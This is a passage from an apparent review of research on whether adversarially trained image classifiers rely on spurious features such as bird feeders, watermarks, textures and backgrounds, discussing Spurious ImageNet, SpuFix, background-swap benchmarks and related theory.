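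A feature outside the object can still be a fair reason. One of the classes is "drake", a male duck, and most people would accept water as weak evidence for a duck. Relying on it heavily is harder to defend. Singla and Feizi added noise to different regions of the drake pictures and measured the effect on a standard ResNet-50, whose accuracy on them was 95.4% without noise. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on the bird's own features lowered it by at most 4.6. They ran this test only on standard networks, so it doesn't show how heavily the robust one depended on the water.

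### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Neuhaus and colleagues used a stricter test. They searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for harmful features, which can make a network predict a class even when its object is absent. Their network was another robust ResNet-50, trained to resist changes measured in several norms.

Single neurons are awkward to work with because the most important ones for a class often respond to the same thing. For "hummingbird", Singla and Feizi's top five neurons did not reveal the bird feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked at combinations of neurons. For a given class, they multiplied each neuron's value by its weight in the class score, which gives a list of 2,048 contributions, ψ(x), for each picture x. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions v₁, v₂, … in which these lists vary most across the class's training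 pictures. The class score can then be written as

score(x) = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

αₗ(x) = (sum of the entries of vₗ) × (vₗ · (ψ(x) − ψ̄))

where ψ̄ is the average list for the class and αₗ(x) is the amount that component l adds to the score. One of the hummingbird components corresponded to a feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the training pictures.

To see what a component detects, Neuhaus and colleagues changed a plain grey picture, within an ℓ2 budget of 30, to maximize αₗ. If the result shows a feeder and no bird, but the network still classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feature is probably harmful. They did this for 128 components per class and kept the ten whose pictures gave the highest confidence. A researcher then marked a component as spurious if it met three conditions: the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object,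 the five most activating training pictures consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly fell outside the object. The work took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained, in 233 classes.

Generated pictures can mislead, so the team also looked for real photographs. They sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by αₗ and picked out those showing the spurious feature without the object. The network classified feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeder pictures contained bees, which have their own ImageNet class, but the network still labeled these pictures "hummingbird".

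They used such photographs to build a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each of 100 features. Two people had to agree that each picture contained the feature but not the object, and at least two of four networks had to misclassify it. A network's score for a class is again an AUC, here the chance that it gives the class a higher probability for a random test picture of the object than for a random picture with only the spurious feature. A network that ignored the feature should score close to 1.

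### Repairing the network with SpuFix

Once people have rejected a component, Neuhaus and colleagues can stop it from raising the score. Their repair, SpuFix, subtracts the positive part of every rejected component:

repaired score(x) = score(x) − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0), summed over the rejected components

Suppose a picture of a bee on a feeder gets a bee score of 5 and a hummingbird score of 8, of which 6 comes from the feeder component. SpuFix removes those 6 points, which lowers the hummingbird score to 2 and changes the answer to "bee". SpuFix doesn't change components that lower the score, and the network needs no retraining.

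For other networks, the team matches each rejected component to the direction in the new network's contributions that rises and falls most closely with αₗ over the class's training pictures, then subtracts its positive part in the same way. The table shows results for two robust networks and four standard ones. ConvNeXt-L and EVA-G are newer designs, and EVA-G was trained on a much larger collection of pictures before its ImageNet training.

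| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious ImageNet score | Accuracy after SpuFix | Score after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (Neuhaus and colleagues) | 57.4% | 0.630 | 56.8% | 0.763 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (Singla and Feizi) | 57.9% | 0.651 | 57.2% | 0.764 |
| ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 0.748 | 82.8% | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 0.803 | 84.8% | 0.819 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.851 | 81.2% | 0.860 |
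| EVA-G | 89.8% | 0.919 | 89.8% | 0.925 |

The two robust networks have the lowest scores of all the networks tested, but the comparison is biased against them, so it doesn't show that adversarial training made them rely more on spurious features. The first robust network was used to rank the candidate pictures by its components, and it was also one of the four networks whose errors decided which pictures were included. Singla and Feizi's network wasn't used in the selection, but it has the same design and similar training. Both robust networks are also far less accurate than the others, so they probably give real hummingbirds lower probabilities, which would lower their scores whatever features they used.

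The scores for single classes are harder to dismiss. The first robust network scored 0.279 for "flagpole", which means it usually gave that label more confidence on a picture of a US flag with no pole than on a test picture of an actual flagpole. SpuFix raised the score to 0.819. The team also collected 30 pictures by hand, without using any network's answers, ten each of bird feeders, canal-side buildings and US flags. The robust network labelled 21 of them "hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole" before SpuFix and seven afterwards.

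### Legible features can still be bad reasons

Engstrom and colleagues treated the recognisable features of robust networks as a sign that those networks were closer to human perception. Singla and Feizi, and Neuhaus and colleagues, used the same property to find features that people reject. A labeller can recognise a feeder in a picture generated from a robust network and object to the model relying on it, but can't do this with the noise generated from a standard network. Robustness therefore makes a model's reasons easier for an auditor to see, but the auditor may fail the model because of them.

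Standard networks rely on the rejected features too. Neuhaus and colleagues found many photographs of feeders, graffiti and plants that also misled three standard networks, and they conclude that the training pictures are the main cause. Adversarial training doesn't correct this, because small pixel changes can't remove something as large as a feeder.

*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports another such feature in a robust ResNet-50. The method searches for a limited change to an ordinary photograph that makes the network as confident as possible in a chosen class. Changing a photograph of a coral reef towards "tiger shark" produced a shark, but changing it towards "white shark" produced a grid and no shark. Many of the white-shark training pictures show parts of the cage that protects the photographer. People can easily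 recognize the grid, but they would not want a shark detector to depend on it.

### Watermarks

The best-known case of a classifier that relied on a mark comes from Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 labelled photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) studied a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of a picture. The classifier recognised horses well, but a method that divides its score among the pixels showed that much of the horse score came from the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. Without the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

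The neural network in the study did not rely on the tag, although people often tell this story as a warning about neural networks. Its score came from the horse and rider and hardly changed when the researchers cut out the tag. It did use a different shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding added to make the pictures square. The horse tag shows that a mark can become a shortcut, but it isn't direct evidence about robust networks because neither classifier was adversarially trained.

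The same goes for the best-known ImageNet case, in which many training pictures of cartons have Chinese characters printed across them, usually in the centre. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), VGG16, a widely used network, relies on these characters to answer "carton". In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) placed seven random characters on each of 998 pictures and measured how well every class score in 20 networks separated the marked pictures from the originals. The score for "carton" responded to Chinese characters, and so did the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to them.

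Bykov and colleagues also tried Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits. The classes that responded most to these included "web site" and "book jacket", which tend to have writing on them. The same detector for writing can therefore be a reason people would endorse for "book jacket" and a shortcut for "carton".

None of their 20 networks was adversarially trained. Robust training arguably would not have helped, because the mark is too large for the attacks used in training to remove. Suppose its characters cover 1,000 pixels and shift each of the three colour values by 0.3. Removing them is an ℓ2 change of √(3,000 × 0.3²), or about 16.4, more than five times the budget of 3 used to train Singla and Feizi's network. In ℓ∞ the change is 0.3, about nineteen times the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255. Within that budget, an attacker could remove a mark only if it shifted each value by at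 most four brightness levels. This argument implies only that robust training permits a network to rely on the characters. A robust network could still ignore them, as the neural network ignored the horse tag.

### A watermark test on a robust network

Boreiko and colleagues tested a robust network on a natural watermark. While generating pictures for the class "Granny Smith", they kept getting something that looked like text. Almost none of the apples in the training pictures have writing on them, so the researchers checked the pictures by hand. They found watermarks on 90 of about 1,300 pictures, including 53 from the photo agency iStockphoto.

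They then added an imitation of that mark to the test pictures of every class. In the table, precision is the share of a network's "Granny Smith" answers that are correct. NS-B7 is a much more accurate network trained using 300 million extra pictures.

| Network | Accuracy, all classes | With watermark | Precision, Granny Smith | With watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% | 50.4% | 61.1% | 43.8% |
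| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| NS-B7 | 86.6% | 84.1% | 90.3% | 68.3% |

The robust network learned the watermark as a feature of apples. In one example, it classified a picture as a bell pepper with 95% confidence, but as a "Granny Smith" after the watermark was added. This is the clearest available case of a robust network relying on a mark, because only the mark changed and the network's answers moved towards the class the researchers had predicted.

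The effect is small, though. If the test set had 30 Granny Smith pictures, which fits the published percentages, the watermark raised the robust network's wrong "Granny Smith" answers from 14 to 27 and the standard ResNet-50's from 3 to 22. These are few errors for a test set covering a thousand classes, so the watermark probably changes the answer in doubtful cases and seldom overrides a clear object. The robust network gained fewer new errors than the standard one, but the counts are too low and cover too few networks to attribute the difference to adversarial training. The fall in overall accuracy is also weak evidence of a learned shortcut, since the watermark's lines resemble objects such as safety pins and bows.

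### Marks that researchers plant

Planted marks allow a more controlled test, because the researcher decides how large the mark is and how well it predicts the label. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, added two kinds of mark to the CIFAR-10 training pictures. One was a faint pattern over the whole picture that changed no pixel value by more than 8/255. The other was a single pixel, set to an extreme colour at a position that depended on the class. They trained networks on the marked pictures and tested them on unmarked ones, where guessing would score 10%. They also trained some of the networks with Cutout, which hides a random square of each picture, or RandAugment, which applies random distortions.

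| Training method | No mark | Faint pattern | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.0% | 19.6% | 15.6% |
| Standard with Cutout | 94.8% | 25.8% | 61.7% |
| Standard with RandAugment | 94.9% | 51.7% | 71.2% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 82.7% | 83.0% | 11.1% |
| Adversarial with Cutout | 84.6% | 84.2% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial with RandAugment | 85.5% | 85.1% | 44.9% |

Adversarial training completely removed the network's reliance on the faint pattern. The attack used in training can cancel any change of up to 8/255, so the pattern no longer reliably predicted the label and the network had to learn what the objects look like. The network still relied on the pixel because an attack with the same budget can barely change it. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, 0.5, would not have helped much either, because resetting one pixel can take an ℓ2 change of up to √3, or about 1.7.

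Adversarial training also lowered accuracy when combined with a method that helped. The network trained on the one-pixel set reached 71.2% accuracy with RandAugment alone, but 44.9% when adversarial training was added. With Cutout, adding adversarial training lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 24.6%. These drops are far larger than the one adversarial training caused on unmarked data. The likely reason, as with the hospital tag, is that the attack weakens genuine features but not the shortcut.

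This is strong evidence that a robust feature can be tiny and meaningless, but the set-up is extreme. Every training picture had the pixel, and it predicted the label perfectly, whereas only about 4% of the Granny Smith pictures had the iStockphoto mark. Adversarial training also doesn't always remove the effect of faint patterns. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports accuracy of only 74.5%, 21.5 points below normal, after adversarial training on pictures with a newer kind of planted pattern. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy anyway, which may explain part of that gap.

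In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) watermarked each training picture with a visible handwritten number for its class. Standard networks trained on these pictures stayed below 40% accuracy on unmarked CIFAR-10 pictures. They call the watermarks "non-robust signals", meaning that a network which relies on them fails on ordinary pictures. But a number blended in at half strength is a robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, since no small pixel change removes it. Evtimov and colleagues do not report testing whether adversarial training would have solved the problem, though a reader who confuses the two senses could easily conclude that it would have.

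In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small patch to a few training pictures and gives them all the same label, so that the patch later triggers that label on any picture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues that such a patch is a shortcut that an adversary introduces on purpose. Studies conflict on whether adversarial training protects against these attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that training with the usual norm-based budgets fails against patches, while training against spatial changes to the picture gives significant protection. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), however, a planted patch worked very reliably after standard training but no more than 5% of the time after adversarial training.

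The second result is a counterexample to the idea that robust networks always learn a large mark. The reason may be that a backdoor conflicts with the rest of the training data. When a picture of a dog has a patch added and is labeled "horse", the network has to learn an exception to what the ordinary dog pictures teach it. Natural shortcuts usually don't require an exception. For example, a watermark on a picture of an apple predicts the same label as the apple itself.

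Networks can also have such triggers without anyone planting them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched five adversarially trained ImageNet networks for patches that would make them predict a chosen class. In networks trained with small ℓ2 budgets, it consistently found patches that worked more than 70% of the time. A search for a different type of trigger succeeded on 20% of pictures at a budget of 1 but on 60% at a budget of 3, so a larger budget didn't reliably give better protection. Overall, adversarial training helped somewhat.

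### Texture and shape

The evidence on texture gives more support to the view that robust networks recognise images as people do. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When the answer given matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and a standard ResNet-50 about 22% of the time. If standard networks rely on texture and people don't, a training method that moves networks towards shape should bring them closer to human reasons.

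Adversarial training does shift networks from texture toward shape. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared standard and robust versions of three network designs and found that the standard ones mostly followed texture and the robust ones mostly shape. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) extended the comparison to more designs and to both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training, and looked for an explanation in spatial frequency, which describes how fine or coarse the detail in an image is. The correlations across 144 classifiers pointed the same way.

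When Chen and colleagues examined single neurons, they found that those in robust networks more often detected simple things such as colours and textures, and less often whole objects. A network can apparently classify images by shape while its neurons respond to simpler patterns, so a cue-conflict test doesn't establish what those neurons detect.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original claim that standard networks are biased towards texture. They object to making networks choose between conflicting cues, so they suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and measured how much performance fell each time. By that measure, standard convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, the form of small parts rather than the outline of the whole object.

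Their objection matters here because a cue-conflict score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a standard network gives the shape answer for 20% of the pictures and the texture answer for 60%, so its shape bias is 25%. If a robust network gives the shape answer for the same 20% but the texture answer for only 5%, its shape bias is 80%, though it is no better at recognising shapes. Part of the reported shift could therefore come from reduced sensitivity to texture rather than greater use of shape. The shift is well supported, but Burgert and colleagues' work makes it less clear that robust networks have replaced reliance on texture with a human-like reliance on shape.

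Adversarial training should affect low-contrast textures more than high-contrast ones. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 can erase a texture if its pixel values stay within four brightness levels of their average. The fine grain of a plain wall or an animal's short, even coat may be that faint. A zebra's stripes might vary by 100 levels, so the same attacker could barely reduce their contrast.

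With an ℓ2 budget, the area matters as well. Flattening a texture with a swing of *a* over *n* pixel values takes an ℓ2 change of *a*√*n*. In a picture with 150,528 values, a budget of 3 can flatten a swing of about four levels if the texture fills a quarter of the picture, but about 20 levels if it fills only 1%. Adversarial training thus discourages the use of faint textures, and of moderate ones in small regions, but leaves the model free to use bold ones. Wu and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since the faint pattern disappeared, but their pattern was synthetic.

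Whether a network improves by relying less on texture depends on the task. Leopards and jaguars have similar outlines, and zoologists tell them apart by the patterns of their coats. Dermatologists examine the surface of a mole as well as its edge. Texture is a reason people would endorse for these tasks, and a network that ignored it would be worse at them. Shape can also be a shortcut. Bird feeders and shark cages have distinctive shapes, so a network that has shifted from texture to shape can easily recognise them and could use them to identify birds and sharks.

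## Does adversarial training increase reliance on backgrounds?

The bird feeder and watermark examples show that a network can still rely on shortcuts after adversarial training, but not whether the training strengthens or weakens that reliance. Backgrounds are a good way to test this because researchers can cut an object out of one photograph, paste it into another and see whether the network's answer changes, without first finding out which features each network has learned.

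Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi make the main case that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They derive the effect in a linear model and then look for it in real networks.

### Why a shortcut helps against an attacker

Moayeri and colleagues start with a model that predicts a number Y from core and spurious features. Y is a weighted sum of the core features plus random noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but contain no further information about Y. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of all the features, with weights θ, and an attacker can shift the features by up to ε in some ℓp norm.

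Suppose the prediction for an unaltered input is off by e. The attacker can push it further in the wrong direction by at most ε‖θ‖q, so the worst squared error is (|e| + ε‖θ‖q)². Here ‖θ‖q is the size of the weights in the dual norm, the one for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. If the features and the noise are normally distributed, averaging over all inputs gives a closed form for the adversarial loss:

L(θ) = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖q)²

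where σ² is the mean squared error on unaltered inputs, c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36. With a budget of zero, the loss is just σ², and the best weights are the true ones, which are zero for every spurious feature. With a larger budget, the size of the weights matters as well, and spreading them over spurious features can make them smaller.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, because an ℓ∞ attacker can shift every feature by the full ε at once.

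For example, suppose a core feature has variance 1 and a spurious feature copies it exactly in the training data. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same predictions on unaltered training data, but the second pair has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.71 instead of 1. An ℓ2 attacker must then divide the budget between two features and can shift the prediction only 71% as far. The ℓ1 norm is 1 for both pairs, so an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the prediction equally far in either case.

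With noise of standard deviation 0.1, using the copy lowers the loss under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.1 from 0.036 to 0.026. But if the copy became unrelated to the core feature and kept the same variance, the mean squared error of the (0.5, 0.5) model on unaltered inputs would rise from 0.01 to 0.51, while the error of the (1, 0) model would stay at 0.01.

ℓ∞ training also favours the copy if the copy is on a larger scale. Suppose its values are three times those of the core feature. A weight of 0.33 on the copy then does the work of a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the ℓ1 norm falls to 0.33. The table shows which weights limit the attacker most while leaving predictions on unaltered data unchanged. The core feature's weight comes first in each pair.

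| Scale of the copy | Best weights against ℓ2 | Copy's share of the prediction | Best weights against ℓ∞ | Copy's share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.8, 0.4) | 20% | (1, 0) | 0% |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | any split | 0–100% |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.3) | 90% | (0, 0.33) | 100% |

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern with five features, two of them core, and imperfect correlations. They measured reliance as the spurious features' share of the squared weights. This share rose with the attack budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but under ℓ∞ attacks the model did not rely on the spurious features until the researchers scaled those features up. Under ℓ1 attacks with a large budget, the share levelled off at 60%, the proportion of features that were spurious. An ℓ1 attacker's damage depends only on the largest weight, so the best defence is to make all the weights equal, whether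 the features are core or spurious.

The theory's assumptions somewhat favour its conclusion. With enough data, ordinary training in this model ignores the spurious features completely, so adversarial training can only increase reliance on them. Real networks already use backgrounds after ordinary training, so adversarial training could also reduce that reliance. The theory also treats core and spurious features as separate inputs. That is reasonable for an animal and its surroundings, which occupy different pixels, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't fit a shortcut such as colour, which can share pixels with the object.

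### Swapping the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built the benchmark that much of this research uses in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, and called the result ImageNet-9. They then made two versions of the test pictures by pasting each object onto a new background, taken from another picture of the same class in one version and from a picture of a random class in the other.

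The background gap is a model's accuracy with same-class backgrounds minus its accuracy with random ones. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so rough edges around the object should affect them about equally. A standard ResNet-50 scored 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones, a gap of 6.0 percentage points. People often have good reason to use backgrounds, but Xiao and colleagues note that most ImageNet objects are easy to recognise. When people can plainly see an animal, few would accept the background as a reason to label it as something else.

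Moayeri and colleagues measured this gap for 20 robust networks. For both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, they tested five networks with ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five with ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger gap than the standard baselines, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. In the most extreme case, a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for a standard ResNet-50.

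The linear theory predicts this difference between the norms, and the size of backgrounds may help explain it. Suppose a network uses the average brightness of a region. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3 can shift that average by 3/√n, where n is the number of pixel values in the region. That is 0.015 for an object that fills a quarter of the picture and 0.009 for a background that fills the rest. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 can shift both averages by 0.016. A larger area therefore makes the average harder to shift with an ℓ2 attack, but not with an ℓ∞ attack.

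The second benchmark, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's representation fixed and trained a new final layer on these pictures. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than the standard network of the same design. This could mean that robust networks represent backgrounds more strongly, or that they represent the fine details of birds less well, which would leave the new layer with little besides the background to use.

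A third test adds noise to the object or to its surroundings and compares how much each reduces accuracy. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, noise on the object mattered relatively less in networks trained against larger perturbations, whichever norm the attack used. On a version of Salient ImageNet with all thousand ImageNet classes, this was true only of networks trained against ℓ2 attacks. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that the shortcuts in the thousand-class dataset are on a smaller scale, which would fit the theory. With that many classes, another class probably has a similar background, so a small change is enough to make the background point to the wrong class.

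They also tested the networks on two sets of difficult pictures. ImageNet-C distorts objects and backgrounds alike with blur, noise and other effects. For ObjectNet, workers photographed household objects in their own homes, often in unusual places and from odd angles. Robust networks are less accurate on ordinary pictures, so the researchers divided each network's accuracy on the difficult pictures by its ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The ratio was about the same for robust and standard networks on ImageNet-C, but lower for robust networks on ObjectNet.

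ObjectNet changes an object's rotation and the viewpoint as well as the background, so the result that Moayeri and colleagues attribute to shortcuts may partly reflect changes in the object's outline, as when a chair is seen from below. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) similarly argues that reliance on backgrounds can't be the only reason some models do worse on CounterAnimals, a newer benchmark of natural photographs with misleading backgrounds. ImageNet-9 is better evidence because it changes only the background around the same object.

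### A planted shortcut that raises robust accuracy

Conversely, a shortcut can make a network more robust. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures by raising every value in one colour channel by 0.25. In the strongest version, they tinted 95% of the pictures in five classes red and 95% of those in the other five green, and gave the remaining 5% of each group the opposite tint. They trained ResNet-18s on these pictures in the ordinary way, then attacked the networks on test pictures with the same pattern of tints.

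The tint only narrows ten classes to five, but networks were still more accurate when it predicted the class more reliably. This benefit was up to four times as large under attack as on unaltered pictures. Removing the tint takes an ℓ2 change of √(1,024 × 0.25²) = 8, which is sixteen times the usual CIFAR-10 attack budget. An attacker limited to that budget can therefore erase much of the evidence about the object but can barely change the tint.

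A second version used adversarially trained networks and real backgrounds. The researchers fine-tuned each network separately on ImageNet-9 pictures with same-class backgrounds and on ones with random backgrounds. They then attacked each fine-tuned network on test pictures with the same type of background, using the norm and budget from its original training. Every network was more accurate, with and without attacks, when the backgrounds matched the class. In nearly all cases, the gain was larger under attack.

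This is a problem for anyone who treats robust accuracy as evidence that a model relies on good reasons. When backgrounds in the test set help predict the label, robust accuracy rises, usually by more than ordinary accuracy does. A developer who removed the link between backgrounds and labels could therefore get a network that relied more on the object but had lower robust accuracy.

### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance

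Moayeri and colleagues repeated their tests on WideResNets and found that some of the ℓ∞ networks had smaller background gaps than the standard one. They suspect that lower accuracy explains part of this, because a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose. But they concede that their theory can't explain a real decrease, since it only allows a network trained with ℓ∞ to ignore a spurious feature or use it more.

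Adversarial training can reduce reliance on the shortcut in the model that Wang and colleagues analyse, because the model's core feature is noisy and even an ordinary classifier benefits from the shortcut. A rough calculation, simpler than theirs, shows why the outcome depends on how often the shortcut agrees with the label and how well each feature separates the two classes.

Suppose both features have a standard deviation of 1 and lie on average 1 unit from zero, on the side of the class they indicate. The core feature always indicates the correct class, while the shortcut does so in 75% of cases. Averaged over all the data, the core feature lies 1 unit towards the correct class and the shortcut lies 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 units towards it. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 reduces both averages by 0.1, which is 10% of the core feature's average and 20% of the shortcut's. A classifier trained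 on the attacked data should therefore rely relatively more on the core feature.

Now suppose that the shortcut agrees with the label in 99% of cases and lies 2 units from zero. Its average advantage is 1.96, and the same attack removes only 5% of it. The core feature still loses 10%, so the attack weakens the core feature proportionally more. If the core feature instead lies 2 units from zero and the shortcut 1 unit, the percentages swap and the attack weakens the shortcut more, even though the shortcut still agrees with the label in 99% of cases.

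Wang and colleagues confirmed their results on synthetic data with two features. Standard adversarial training gave a similar pattern. They saw no consistent improvement with ℓ2 perturbations. This agrees with the tests on real networks, where ℓ2 training increased reliance more often than ℓ∞ training did.

The main theoretical results use a budget of only 0.01, with features that lie between 0.5 and 3 units from zero. They show which way a weak attack pushes a linear classifier, but a strong attack may push a deep network differently. Applying the results to photographs would also require measuring how well an animal and its background each separate the classes, which Wang and colleagues say is still difficult. The theory can explain why results differ between networks, but it can't yet predict what adversarial training will do to a particular one.

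### Weaker networks and newer ones

Less accurate networks usually have larger background gaps, even without adversarial training. The robust networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested were much less accurate than the standard ones. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 classified 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 75.8% for the standard ResNet-50. The robust network's background gap might therefore be larger because it is a weaker classifier in general.

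*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of the ImageNet-9 gap for 326 networks, which lets us check this and see whether the problem persists in newer designs. The table shows some of the results, converted from "object focus", which is one minus the gap.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76% | 7 |
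| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64% | 12 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Standard | 78% | 6 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Adversarial | 68% | 9 |
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 70% | 12 |
| MobileNetV3 (small) | Standard | 68% | 16 |
| AlexNet | Standard | 57% | 20 |
| ViT-S | Adversarial | 73% | 6 |
| ViT-B | Adversarial | 77% | 5 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 77% | 6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Adversarial | 77% | 5 |

Both older designs have a larger gap after adversarial training, as the earlier tests suggest. But the robust ResNet-50 has the same gap as a more accurate standard ResNet-18, and the robust WideResNet has a much smaller gap than a standard MobileNetV3 of the same accuracy. Even the starkest ℓ2 case isn't unusual for its accuracy. Its gap is 18.9% of an accuracy that can't exceed 100%, so the gap is at most 18.9 points, while AlexNet has a gap of 20 points with almost the same ImageNet accuracy.

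Much of the increase may therefore be a side effect of lost accuracy. The comparison is imperfect, because MobileNetV3 is a very small network and AlexNet a very old one, and they may depend on backgrounds for other reasons. The cause also makes little difference to someone choosing between a standard and a robust ResNet-50, since the robust one is more easily misled by the background either way.

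Newer robust networks do much better. Hesse and colleagues compared 11 adversarially trained networks with their standard counterparts. The average gap was 7 points for the robust networks and 6 for the standard ones. This difference was not statistically significant, and the two older designs account for much of it. Adversarial training still lowered average accuracy from 82% to 74%, so a network can lose some accuracy without having a noticeably larger gap.

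This is the best evidence against a general rule that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds, but it probably covers only one norm. The accuracies of the robust ResNet-50 and WideResNet match those of the ℓ∞ networks with a budget of 4/255 in the earlier tests. If developers also trained the newer networks against ℓ∞ attacks, as is usual for ImageNet, the comparison does not show whether ℓ2 training still increases the gap in newer designs. The earlier evidence for an increase was strongest for ℓ2 training.

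Across all 326 networks, more robust ones tended to rely less on backgrounds, with a rank correlation of 0.45. Accuracy explains part of this, because it correlates with both robustness (0.44) and lower reliance on backgrounds (0.72). The partial correlation, holding accuracy constant, is about 0.21. Most of these networks had no adversarial training, and nearly all networks without it fall below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. The correlation therefore mostly reflects differences among fragile networks under weaker attacks, and would be a poor guide to whether a robust network uses the background.

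### Small objects

A gap of 5 points on ImageNet-9 may also understate how much a network uses backgrounds, because ImageNet objects tend to be large and close to the centre. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) pasted objects at different sizes and positions onto either their original background, with the object painted out, or a random one. The table shows the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 that scores 80.2% on ordinary pictures.

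| Object's share of the picture | Position | Original background | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Centre | 72.4% | 55.9% |
| One sixteenth | Centre | 45.8% | 11.8% |
| One sixteenth | Corner | 36.7% | 6.8% |

Some of these errors have other causes. A random background can contain a second object, and a network that names the larger of the two hasn't necessarily used a shortcut. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman found that people also depend more on context when an object is very small. Still, the fall from 36.7% to 6.8% is about 30 points, while standard ResNet-50s have a gap of 6 or 7 points on ImageNet-9. Fatima and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks, so the small gaps of the newer robust ones might grow when the object fills only a sixteenth of the picture.

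Training on altered backgrounds reduces reliance on backgrounds much more directly. When Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of pictures from every combination of size, position and background, its accuracy on small objects in the corner of a random background rose to 54.5%. Xiao and colleagues had compared several remedies on ImageNet-9 and found that adversarial training with the usual norms did not help. Training on objects with random backgrounds almost eliminated the gap but lowered accuracy on the original pictures, where the background is often a useful clue.

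## Do robust models agree with people outside the perturbation set?

Swapping the background changes something that a classifier should mostly ignore. Researchers can also change the object itself and see whether the classifier's answer changes with it. A robustness test doesn't check this, because it only requires the answer to stay the same under changes that people ignore. A classifier that also ignores changes people care about can pass just as easily. If someone edits a picture of a horse until people see a deer, and the classifier still answers "horse", its robustness score doesn't reflect the error.

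### Answers that stay the same when they should change

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) named this failure excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. An invariance-based adversarial example changes people's answer but not the model's, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

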